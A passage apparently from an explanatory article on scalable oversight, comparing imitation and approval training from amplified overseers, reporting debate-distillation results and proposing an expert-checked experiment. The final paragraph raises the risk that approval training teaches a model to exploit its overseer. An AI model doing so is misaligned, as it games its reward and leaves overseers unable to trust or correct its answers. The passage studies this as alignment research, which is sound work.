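The differences were sometimes very small. In one test with another kind of team, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 88.17% on school mathematics before training, 88.12% after copying the reasoning and 88.53% after reinforcement learning. The differences were clearer when a language model rated the quality of the reasoning. The student's coherence score was 1.88 before training, 2.25 after copying the reasoning and 3.96 after reinforcement learning. But the student that copied several solutions was slightly better at breaking problems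 into steps than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Increasing the team from 5 members to 10 or 20 helped the 8-billion-parameter student a little. It did not help a 0.6-billion-parameter student and sometimes made it worse, so a better team, like other strong teachers, can be harder to learn from.

Both signals came from the same debates, which makes this one of the more direct comparisons available. But Luo and colleagues used known answers to discard debates that had gone wrong, so the students learned from a more reliable team than an amplified overseer would be. They also left teams that use software tools to future work. The students never joined the debating team, so there was no second round in which improved students could strengthen the team that taught them.

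### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments compared imitation and approval using the same amplified overseer on questions that people could not check without its help. Wu and colleagues came close, but they compared the signals fairly only on passages that labellers could read for themselves. The studies of mathematics and programming used problems with answer keys.

A direct test could start with two identical copies of M and the same human. One copy would learn to imitate the overseer's answers and the other to give answers the overseer rates highly, and the human would spend the same amount of time on each. After every round, each copy would become the human's new assistant. The experimenters would also need experts who could judge the answers properly but took no part in training, like the people who read whole books for Wu and colleagues.

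The experts' ratings would show whether approval training was still improving the answers or had begun teaching the model to exploit the overseer. They would also show whether the imitator had stopped improving because it could no longer match its overseer. The test would work only for questions that are too hard for the human in the overseer but not for the experts. If the experts can't answer a question either, their ratings can't be used to check the overseer's.
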